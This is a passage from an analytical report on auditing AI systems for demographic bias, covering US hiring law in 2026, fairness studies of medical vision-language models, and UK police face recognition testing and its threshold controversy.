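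Splitting the data by job makes the groups smaller and chance differences larger. An auditor should therefore report the pooled result too, but still count a failure in a particular job as a failure, even if the pooled result passes.

### US employment law in December 2026

#### Federal policy

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify them. Lawyers call this harm disparate impact. Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991, and it remains law, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate impact theory.

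In June 2026, the Justice Department went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution. It argued that they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that this opinion binds only the EEOC. It is not a court ruling and doesn't change the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

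The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for the final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, though such dates often slip.

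Auditors could still calculate an impact ratio after rescission, and New York City's rules include their own definition of the ratio. But employers would lose the EEOC's official method for proving that a test with unequal results is job-related. The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to propose ending its annual report on workforce demographics, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Local Law 144 takes its racial categories from that report, so the city may eventually have to define its own.

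These changes leave employers unsure whether to keep testing for bias. National Law Review suggests that they continue, but through their lawyers, so that the results stay confidential. That protects the employer in court, but applicants and researchers may never learn what the tests found, which makes laws that require publication more important.

#### State laws

States have moved in the other direction, but most of their new rules require notice or forbid discriminatory results without prescribing a test.

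| State | Main rule | Does it require a bias test? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell employees when they use AI | No |
| California | Since October 2025, regulations have applied discrimination law explicitly to automated hiring tools and required employers to keep records for four years | No, but testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence |
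| Connecticut | From October 2027, employers must disclose a tool's purpose and the data it uses | No, but testing can count as evidence |
| Colorado | A 2024 law set out a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | The original text required yearly impact assessments |

Washington Legal Foundation reports that Illinois also forbids using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. In June 2026, the state postponed draft rules on notifying people that would have required detailed disclosures.

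An older Illinois law covers AI analysis of video interviews. Employers must tell applicants about the analysis beforehand, explain how it works and get their consent. An employer that relies solely on the analysis to choose whom to meet in person must report to the state the race and ethnicity of those it accepts and rejects. This reporting requirement comes closer than Local Law 144 to measuring real decisions, but it doesn't cover disability or accent, and a single human check may be enough to avoid it.

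California's regulations state that tools that analyse voice or facial expression may discriminate by race or disability, and that employers may need to offer an alternative. Separate privacy rules will give many Californian applicants further rights over automated decisions from January 2027.

Colorado's law has been the least stable. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in August 2025 and postponed its start from February to June 2026. Employers there who rely on a summary of the original duties may miss changes in the current text.

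#### The Workday case

Lawsuits may test vendors more severely than any of these laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that employers had rejected him every time. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

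In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age claim. The judge did not find in either decision that the software discriminates.

To settle that question, the two sides will need evidence of how the tools treated older applicants at many employers. A Local Law 144 audit could not supply it, because the law does not require data on applicants' ages.

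## Auditing healthcare systems

Missed and late diagnoses are the main harm from a VLM that reads medical scans, so an audit should start with each group's true positive rate, the share of sick patients that the model identifies. This rate is harder to measure than a pass rate in hiring, because disease rates differ between groups and doctors may have misdiagnosed some groups more often than others.

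### Why equal flagging and equal accuracy mislead

HAM10000 is a set of 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions. Among the images from men over 60, 37.7% show a malignant lesion, compared with 6.3% among women aged 40 or under. A perfect model would therefore flag the men's images as malignant about six times as often. It would fail demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group, by 31 percentage points.

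*FairMed-VLM*, a method for training medical VLMs, is judged partly by this measure. Across six sets of medical images, it cut the average parity gap from 14.2% to 6.2% and raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. The gain in accuracy is useful, but the smaller parity gap could come from missing more disease in high-risk groups.

Equal accuracy has a similar flaw. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) aims to shrink the largest accuracy gap between groups, because doctors and patients find equal accuracy easy to understand. Suppose 10 of 100 young patients and 50 of 100 older patients have glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A model that calls every young patient healthy is right 90 times. If it correctly classifies 45 of the older patients with glaucoma and 45 of those without it, it is right 90 times for them too.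 The model is 90% accurate for both groups, but it misses all 10 young patients with glaucoma and only 5 of the 50 older ones.

### When the reference diagnosis is biased

An auditor needs to know which patients are actually sick, and usually relies on past diagnoses. In a hypothetical example, a model trained on doctors' records finds 90% of the sick patients whom doctors diagnosed and none of those they missed.

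| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients whom doctors diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Patients whom the model finds | 81 | 54 |
| True positive rate according to the records | 81 ÷ 90 = 90% | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| Real true positive rate | 81% | 54% |

The model would pass a fairness audit based on the records, although it misses 19 sick people in group A and 46 in group B. A better model that also found 20 of the 40 people in group B whom doctors missed would look worse, because the audit would count those 20 people as false alarms.

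The best-known real case of a biased reference involved a widely used healthcare algorithm, not a VLM. Obermeyer and colleagues, cited in the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, found that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill.

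Biopsies, laboratory tests and later follow-up are better references than an old diagnosis. But biopsy results exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to biopsy. If doctors biopsy fewer suspicious moles on dark skin, the cancers they miss will not enter the test set as cancers. An auditor can reduce this problem by following up a random sample of patients whom both the doctor and the model classified as healthy.

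### Chest X-rays and underdiagnosis

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of bias in a medical VLM. It mainly tests CheXzero, a contrastive model that started from CLIP and was then trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The model compared each X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

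| Dataset | Place | Images | Race recorded? | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | Yes | Software that read the original reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | Yes | Software, plus radiologists for a test set of 666 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No | Software that read the original reports |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | No | Doctors for 39,053 images, software for the rest |
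| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | No | Radiologists |

Yang and colleagues measured how often the model reported "no finding" in the MIMIC dataset when an X-ray showed a problem. These errors were more common for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and even more common for combinations of these groups, such as Black women. The error rate for women aged 18 to 40 was about 20 percentage points higher than for women over 80.

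Groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms. This suggests that the model was more likely to label patients "healthy" if they came from groups that are less often ill. If so, a lower threshold would find more disease but also cause more false alarms. The group sizes match those of the full MIMIC dataset, which supplied CheXzero's training data, so the model had probably seen many of the images in training. But similar gaps appeared in datasets from other hospitals.

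PadChest made it possible to test the model on 48 findings for which it had never had labels. For 31 of them, the rates at which the model missed the finding in women and in men differed by more than 5 percentage points. For 45, the rates for patients over 80 and for those aged 18 to 40 differed by more than 20 points. The largest age gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck, but it came from only 163 images, of which probably few showed young adults.

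#### The comparison with radiologists

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on CheXpert's 666 test images. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. CheXzero's AUC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, and it did about as well as the radiologists or better. But its rate of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women.

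This is good evidence that a model can match experts in accuracy without matching them in fairness, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Black patients account for 5.4% of CheXpert's images, so a test set with the same mix would contain about 36 images of them, and even fewer of Black women with a given condition. One reported p-value is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is implausibly small for a comparison based on 666 images and three radiologists. The researchers probably calculated it from their 1,000 random resamples of the data.

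The reference labels also came from other radiologists. If radiologists generally tend to overlook a condition in Black women, the labels would contain the same error as the readings of the three radiologists who took part, making the three appear fairer than they are.

### Detecting race from a scan

Yang and colleagues then tested whether CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray reveals the patient's sex, age and race. They trained a simple classifier on that representation and tested it on images balanced by all three. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, women with 0.92 and patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience did barely better than chance at identifying race.

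The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the classifier was trained for the task and the radiologists were not. Still, the review of medical VLMs notes that other neural networks can also identify race from images in which human experts can't, and that nobody has explained how.

Deleting the race field from a hospital's records therefore doesn't stop a model from using race. CheXzero's errors differed between groups even though its standard prompts never mentioned race. Written notes can also reveal a patient's race, for example by mentioning an interpreter. It is better to keep race out of the model's input unless there is a medical reason to include it, but store it separately so that auditors can compare groups.

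A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose. Black and white patients may have X-rays from different machines or at different stages of illness, and either could produce a gap between the groups. An auditor can compare patients X-rayed on the same machine, in the same position and with equally severe disease to see whether the gap remains. Adding the patient's group to the prompt doesn't reliably reduce such gaps. When Yang and colleagues added words such as "female", the gaps shrank for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

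### Skin and eye images

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, tried to correct such gaps during training. They first showed that ordinary training can widen them. When they further trained eight VLMs on skin images, AUC rose in all eight, but the largest gap in true positive rates between groups grew in seven.

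Their method, CMAC-MMD, which is also the subject of a 2026 thesis by Zhang, *Strategies to Ensure Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, works in three steps:

1. For each training image, calculate a margin, which is the similarity score for the correct text minus the score for the closest wrong text. If "malignant" is correct and scores 6, and "benign" scores 4, the margin is 2.
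2. Group the margins by combinations of traits, such as women over 60, and measure how far apart the groups' distributions are. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions and not just averages.
3. Add half the average squared distance between groups to the model's usual training penalty, so that the model learns to match images with text and to be similarly sure for every group.

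The model needs patients' traits only during training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six age and gender groups in HAM10000 and on eight age, gender and race groups in Harvard-FairVLMed, a set of 10,000 photographs of the back of the eye. The table includes the gaps they report and those implied by their counts of missed cases.

| | Standard training | CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: AUC | 0.94 | 0.97 |
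| Skin: cancers missed | 64 of 379 | 46 of 379 |
| Skin: largest gap in true positive rate, as reported | 50 points | 26 points |
| Skin: largest gap, calculated from the counts | 28 points | 20 points |
| Glaucoma: AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Glaucoma: cases missed | 549 of 721 | 521 of 721 |
| Glaucoma: largest gap, as reported | 41 points | 31 points |
| Glaucoma: largest gap, calculated from the counts | 30 points | 32 points |

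Both models detected more disease with CMAC-MMD, but the evidence that it made them fairer is weaker. The reported gaps between groups don't match the counts, and the glaucoma gap did not shrink when calculated from the counts. Differences between training runs may explain part of the mismatch. The skin model's test data also included only eight men aged 40 or under with cancer, so one more correct diagnosis would raise their detection rate by 12.5 percentage points.

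A simpler method that changes how much each group counts in training did almost as well on skin images, with the same AUC and a reported gap of 28 points. FairCLIP, an earlier method for VLMs, did worse on glaucoma. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to age, gender and race in turn, AUC fell to 0.67 and the gap rose to 66 points. *FairEnc* (2026) criticises one of FairCLIP's successors for not guaranteeing better fairness and for assuming that everyone in a group is alike.

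Even with CMAC-MMD, the glaucoma model missed 72% of cases. Among white women under 60, it missed 34 of 37 cases, a failure that a comparison by race alone would hide. Hospitals should not screen patients with this model at the threshold that produced these results, even if its confidence is equal across groups.

The method also has a weakness in principle, because it compares margins for sick and healthy patients together. In a group where few people are ill, most of the margins come from healthy patients, so the group's distribution could match another group's even if the model misses most of the sick patients.

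Neither skin dataset in the study records skin tone. This is a serious omission because the results can't show whether the method helps people with dark skin. In a Miami study that Zhang and colleagues cite, 52% of Black patients with melanoma had an advanced stage at diagnosis, compared with 16% of white patients. Another study found that AI assistance widened the gap between primary care doctors' accuracy on light and dark skin by five points. An audit should therefore test how accurately doctors diagnose with the tool, as well as how accurate the tool is alone.

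### General-purpose models on radiology cases

Doctors can also put scans into a general chatbot. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic puzzles from a radiology journal. They wrote eight versions of each patient's history, changing only the race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white) and sex. They gave the models either the images or a written description of them, and used three kinds of prompt.

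GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 81–82% of cases from written descriptions, but in only 48–51% from images. The other two models got 24–29% right from images. These were hard cases, and newer models have replaced all three.

Horiuchi and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that the models showed racial and sex biases. They found 10 significant differences in 216 comparisons by race, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11. By sex, they found 4 in 72, and chance would also produce about 4. Their suggestion that asking a model to "think step by step" may reduce bias is based on these few differences disappearing.

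That doesn't prove the models treat everyone equally. With the basic prompt, for example, GPT-5 diagnosed 48.4% of cases correctly from images when the history described a Black woman and 51.0% when it described a white woman. A larger study might show that such a gap is real. The images were also the same in every version, so the study tests the effect of the word "Black" but not of anything in a Black patient's scan.

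### Stereotyped images of health workers

Besides misdiagnosing patients, a VLM can stereotype health workers. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested four CLIP-type models by having them retrieve the 100 faces in the FairFace dataset that best matched each of 33 healthcare jobs. On average, 96% of the "nurses" were women and 82% of the "cardiologists" were men. Indian people made up 33% of the "surgeons", compared with 14% if the seven racial groups had equal shares.

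The results varied widely between models. Men made up 81% of "dermatologists" in one and 13% in another. This kind of audit is useful for a hospital choosing software to search for images or screen job applicants, but it doesn't test whether a model misses cancer in women.

### What the rules require in December 2026

#### US device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that analyses medical scans for diagnosis as a medical device. Its main guidance on AI devices is still a draft from January 2025, which covers what manufacturers should submit before they sell a device, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity, but it sets no limit on how much performance may differ between groups,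 and FDA guidance is not binding.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finishing its guidance on AI a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA also plans final guidance on pulse oximeters, but as a lower priority. These devices can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, and a VLM that reads patients' notes could repeat the error.

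The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer make agreed updates without a new submission each time. An update can change which patients a model misses, so the plan should require new subgroup tests before each release.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative models. Its discussion paper contains 26 questions, and Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Katten reports that the paper suggests testing devices somewhat as medical schools test trainee doctors, and monitoring the underlying general model as well as the manufacturer's version. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

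After a medical device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports are a poor way to find bias, because a single missed tumour may look like an ordinary error. Only a comparison of many patients can show that the misses occur mostly in one group.

#### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule does not prescribe a subgroup test. The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it, usually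 after a complaint.

The duty to identify tools may not cover an imaging model that has no race field but can detect race from a scan, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

A 2026 rule may also weaken the ban itself. Under the rule, HHS no longer treats unequal effects as enough to establish discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a tool that unintentionally harms Black patients may become harder to challenge.

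#### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device works for its intended patients. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews that evidence before sale. The regulation doesn't list groups for which manufacturers must report separate results. From August 2028, the AI Act's rules on data and bias will also apply to high-risk AI in medical devices.

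| Rule | Subgroup evidence | Who checks after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, recommended in a draft | The manufacturer, with reports of serious harm to the FDA |
| Section 1557 | None prescribed, only reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks | The hospital, and the Office for Civil Rights |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Evidence for the intended patients, with no fixed list of groups | The manufacturer, under the notified body and national authorities |
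| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Representative data and checks for bias, with no set metric | The provider, and market surveillance authorities |

### What these rules leave untested

#### Local patients

None of these rules requires every hospital to test a device on its own patients before using it, yet performance can fall sharply in a new place. When Zhang and colleagues tested their skin model on about 12,000 images from another dataset, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Fairness can also vary between datasets. On MIMIC, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model trained on labelled diseases, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

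A hospital can run a new tool for a few months without showing doctors the results, then compare its output with later diagnoses. The number of sick patients limits what the hospital can learn. If 5% of patients have a disease and a group makes up 10% of patients, 10,000 scans will include only about 50 sick people from that group. If the tool misses 10 of them, its true miss rate for that group could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. Hospitals that use the same tool should therefore combine their counts, and each should also publish its own.

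#### Language and disability

Yang and colleagues also used English prompts for the X-rays from Spain and Vietnam, so their results can't show how a model would handle a note in Spanish or a short English note written through an interpreter. An auditor can pair the same scan with equivalent notes in each language the hospital's staff use, then check whether the diagnosis changes.

None of these studies compared disabled and non-disabled patients. Someone who can't stand may have a chest X-ray lying down, and a curved spine can change how the heart and lungs look. Auditors should deliberately collect such scans, because a random sample will contain few. VLMs also often make unsupported claims about people when a prompt mentions a disability, so auditors should add an irrelevant disability to a patient's note and check whether the model then misses the actual illness.

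#### Models outside device approval

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a general chatbot without medical claims can avoid device review, even if doctors upload scans to it. The Section 1557 rule still covers a hospital that uses the chatbot to support clinical decisions, but the hospital may not know that its doctors are using it this way. The hospital should either block such use or approve specific tasks and audit the chatbot on them with its own prompts.

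Another gap is models that hospitals build for themselves, which EU law exempts from most device requirements under certain conditions. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has argued that the US Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Lighter rules could be reasonable, since a hospital can test its own model on the patients it will serve. But the rules should require hospitals to publish missed diagnoses by group, because no outside buyer will ask for them.

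## Auditing police systems

A false result from a police system can make a suspect of someone who was nowhere near the crime. Auditors can measure this risk better for face matching, which laboratories have tested for decades, than for VLMs. VLMs that describe suspects, search footage by text, flag behaviour or draft reports have had very little testing, so most of the evidence below concerns face matching, which is not a VLM task.

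UK police match faces in three ways. Retrospective searches compare a picture from a crime, such as a CCTV still, with a database of known people. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live systems by March 2026. In officer-initiated searches, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone, then looks for a match.

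A laboratory can count a face matcher's errors because two pictures either show the same person or they don't. There is no agreed correct answer for whether a picture shows "someone acting suspiciously", so a VLM's errors on that task can't be counted the same way. VLMs are also poor at matching faces. FaceLLM-8B, a VLM specialised in faces, has an equal error rate of 5.1%. At that rate, a search of 180,000 pictures would return about 9,000 false matches.

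### False positives and the threshold

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers searches for people who are not in the database:

FPIR = searches for absent people that return a candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for absent people

The threshold is the lowest similarity score that counts as a possible match. Raising it removes false candidates but also loses some correct ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows this trade-off for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the algorithm that UK forces used to search the Police National Database.

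| Threshold | People missed per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False results per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

The best threshold depends partly on how many searches are for people with no picture in the database. If most suspects have never been in custody, a low threshold mainly returns innocent people.

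### The Police National Database test

The laboratory photographed 401 actors, extras and police cadets who had consented to tests of face recognition for policing. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not in it. The test database held about 180,000 pictures, almost all from real custody records, and was split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people.

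At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rates differed greatly between groups.

| Person searched for | FPIR at 0.80 | False results per 1,000 searches at 0.80 | False results per 1,000 searches at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 | 116 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 | 437 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 | 510 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 | 268 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 | 716 |

An audit by ethnicity alone would have reported 5.5% for Black people and missed the difference between Black women and Black men.

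The sample included only 60 Black women, and the standard error for their rate was 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. The rate for white people equals its standard error, as it would if there had been a single false match. The gap between Black and white people is clearly real, but the ratio of about 140 is very imprecise.

When a retrospective search returns a false match, the person whose custody photograph comes up may become a suspect, while the unknown person in the CCTV picture isn't harmed. These two people usually belong to the same demographic group, so FPIR by group is a reasonable but inexact guide to who bears the risk.

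A strict threshold removed the false matches, but the algorithm still missed some racial groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.90, it missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

#### Why the real rates may differ

The real database holds about 19 million custody images, more than 100 times as many as the test database. If each added image had the same small chance of a false match, the 0.04% rate for white people would rise to about 4%. The increase for each group depends on how many similar people the database contains. White men accounted for 69% of arrests in the figures the laboratory used but only 17% of its test database, so the test may understate the false match rate for white men in particular.

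Picture quality matters too. The laboratory's pictures were in focus and showed the whole face, unlike many CCTV stills. Custody photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that an official review found a "sizeable portion" of Scottish images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition.

The police have not revealed their threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting police used, the algorithm found the right person in more than 99% of searches for people in the database. That rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. The Home Office described the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances may have included the setting police routinely used.

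### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

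The police had a real concern, because a lost lead can mean an unsolved rape or burglary. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads they lost. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of correct matches. Either most of the results that disappeared in real use were wrong, or real pictures are so much worse than the test ones that correct matches disappeared too. The council could have found out which by checking how many of a few hundred lost results had identified the right person. Without that check, it had no good basis for accepting the bias again.

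The public learned of the test results in December 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs found out. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

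The Home Office replied that trained staff check every possible match and that no officer acts on the algorithm's result alone. Police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office, which had also bought a replacement algorithm, asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. In a statement from their association (APCC, 2025), several police and crime commissioners attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

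The software's age may explain part of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec released version 5.5, the version police used, in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9. The test therefore supports conclusions about version 5.5, not about Cognitec's current product.

### The replacement algorithm

The replacement comes from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same kinds of picture. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no false results for any group.

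A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is true only at some settings.

| Idemia setting | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at a loose threshold (2,010) | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Missed matches at a strict threshold (7,727) | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

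The gaps in false positives by ethnicity and gender were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of equality because the sample had only 60 Black women. The gap in missed matches between Black women and Black men was significant. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test is more careful and states only that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups.

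In practice, police may not find a setting that avoids both missed and false matches. In the test, the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right person was 3,981. A database 100 times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest wrong score, and blurred CCTV stills will lower the lowest right score. The two ranges could then overlap, and police would again have to choose between the two kinds of error. Even on pictures like those in the test, the algorithm could produce false results for up to about 5% of Black women, because the finding of no false results comes from only 60 of them.

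The Home Office planned operational tests of the new algorithm for early 2026 and expected to introduce it later that year. It is unclear whether this has happened. An HMICFRS inspection published in November 2026 found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. This suggests that police were still using the Cognitec algorithm for at least part of the inspection. Before switching, the Home Office should test the new algorithm on real CCTV stills against the full database, and publish the threshold with the results.

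### What NIST's results show

NIST tests face recognition algorithms that developers around the world submit. In its September 2026 results for one-to-one matching, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, the leaders changed on several benchmarks but gaps between demographic groups persisted, according to Singal (2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

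Summaries of this kind of testing can sound contradictory. Policing Insight reports that NIST found slightly higher false positive rates for non-white faces with the leading algorithms, but all below 0.5%. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a figure from FAS that sounds far worse in its blog post *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The system that led the tests in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

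A system with a tiny error rate in one-to-one matching can still produce many false matches when police search a database. Suppose it falsely matches one in a million pairs of men and 358 in a million pairs of women. The women's rate is only 0.036%, but a police search compares one picture with every picture in the database. If the database has 10,000 pictures of people similar to the person searched for, the expected number of false matches is 0.01 for a man and 3.6 for a woman. Police can lower both numbers by setting a stricter threshold.

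NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects found, however, that some of the most accurate search algorithms had little or no measurable gap in false positives. Large gaps in database searches are therefore avoidable, so a police force can't excuse a biased algorithm as a limit of the technology. It can make small gaps a condition of purchase.

### Whether human reviewers catch false matches

The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithms, so the Home Office's main safeguard, human review, needs separate evidence.

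Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even for people who do it for a living. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people lists of similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so careful selection and training can help, though ordinary practice may not.

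An algorithm's result can also influence the reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces looked. Some pairs had a label giving an earlier decision about whether the faces matched. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. A police reviewer is in a similar position, because every face on the list has already been selected as a possible match.

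Review can also reduce the number of errors without reducing the disparity. At the 0.80 threshold, 1,000 searches produce about 99 false results for Black women and 1 for white women. If reviewers reject 90% of the false results in each group, about 10 remain for Black women and 0.1 for white women, so Black women are still 99 times as likely to be affected. The ratio would grow if reviewers were worse at telling Black women apart, which is plausible because people generally find faces of other races harder to distinguish.

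Small failure rates matter because police run so many searches. CaraComp reports the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. People would therefore have about 216,000 searches to review. If they accepted a wrong face in 1% of those, investigators would receive about 2,200 wrong leads a year.

#### What police did with the results

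The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, meaning a lead to check, rather than evidence. Others did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The Home Office had stated that investigators "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry", but they didn't always follow this safeguard.

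False face matches have contributed to wrongful arrests. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary more than 100 miles away. In the US, FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false face matches as of March 2026, and called such errors "as much human as machine". *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated a possible match from a search as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest.

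Nine cases are too few to calculate an error rate, and the true number is probably higher. A suspect may never learn that a face search started the investigation, particularly if police keep no record of it. The UK inspectors found that police did not always log their searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that in August 2026 the data protection regulator asked forces for clearer records and checks on accuracy and bias. The regulator also found that forces complied with the rules less often in retrospective searches than in live ones.

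An auditor can test human review by secretly adding searches with known answers to the reviewers' normal work. Half of these searches could be for people who aren't in the database, so every candidate the system returns is wrong. The auditor would measure how many false matches the reviewers accept for each group, and whether a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision catches the first one's mistakes.

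### Bias in the tool, the database and the choice of whom to scan

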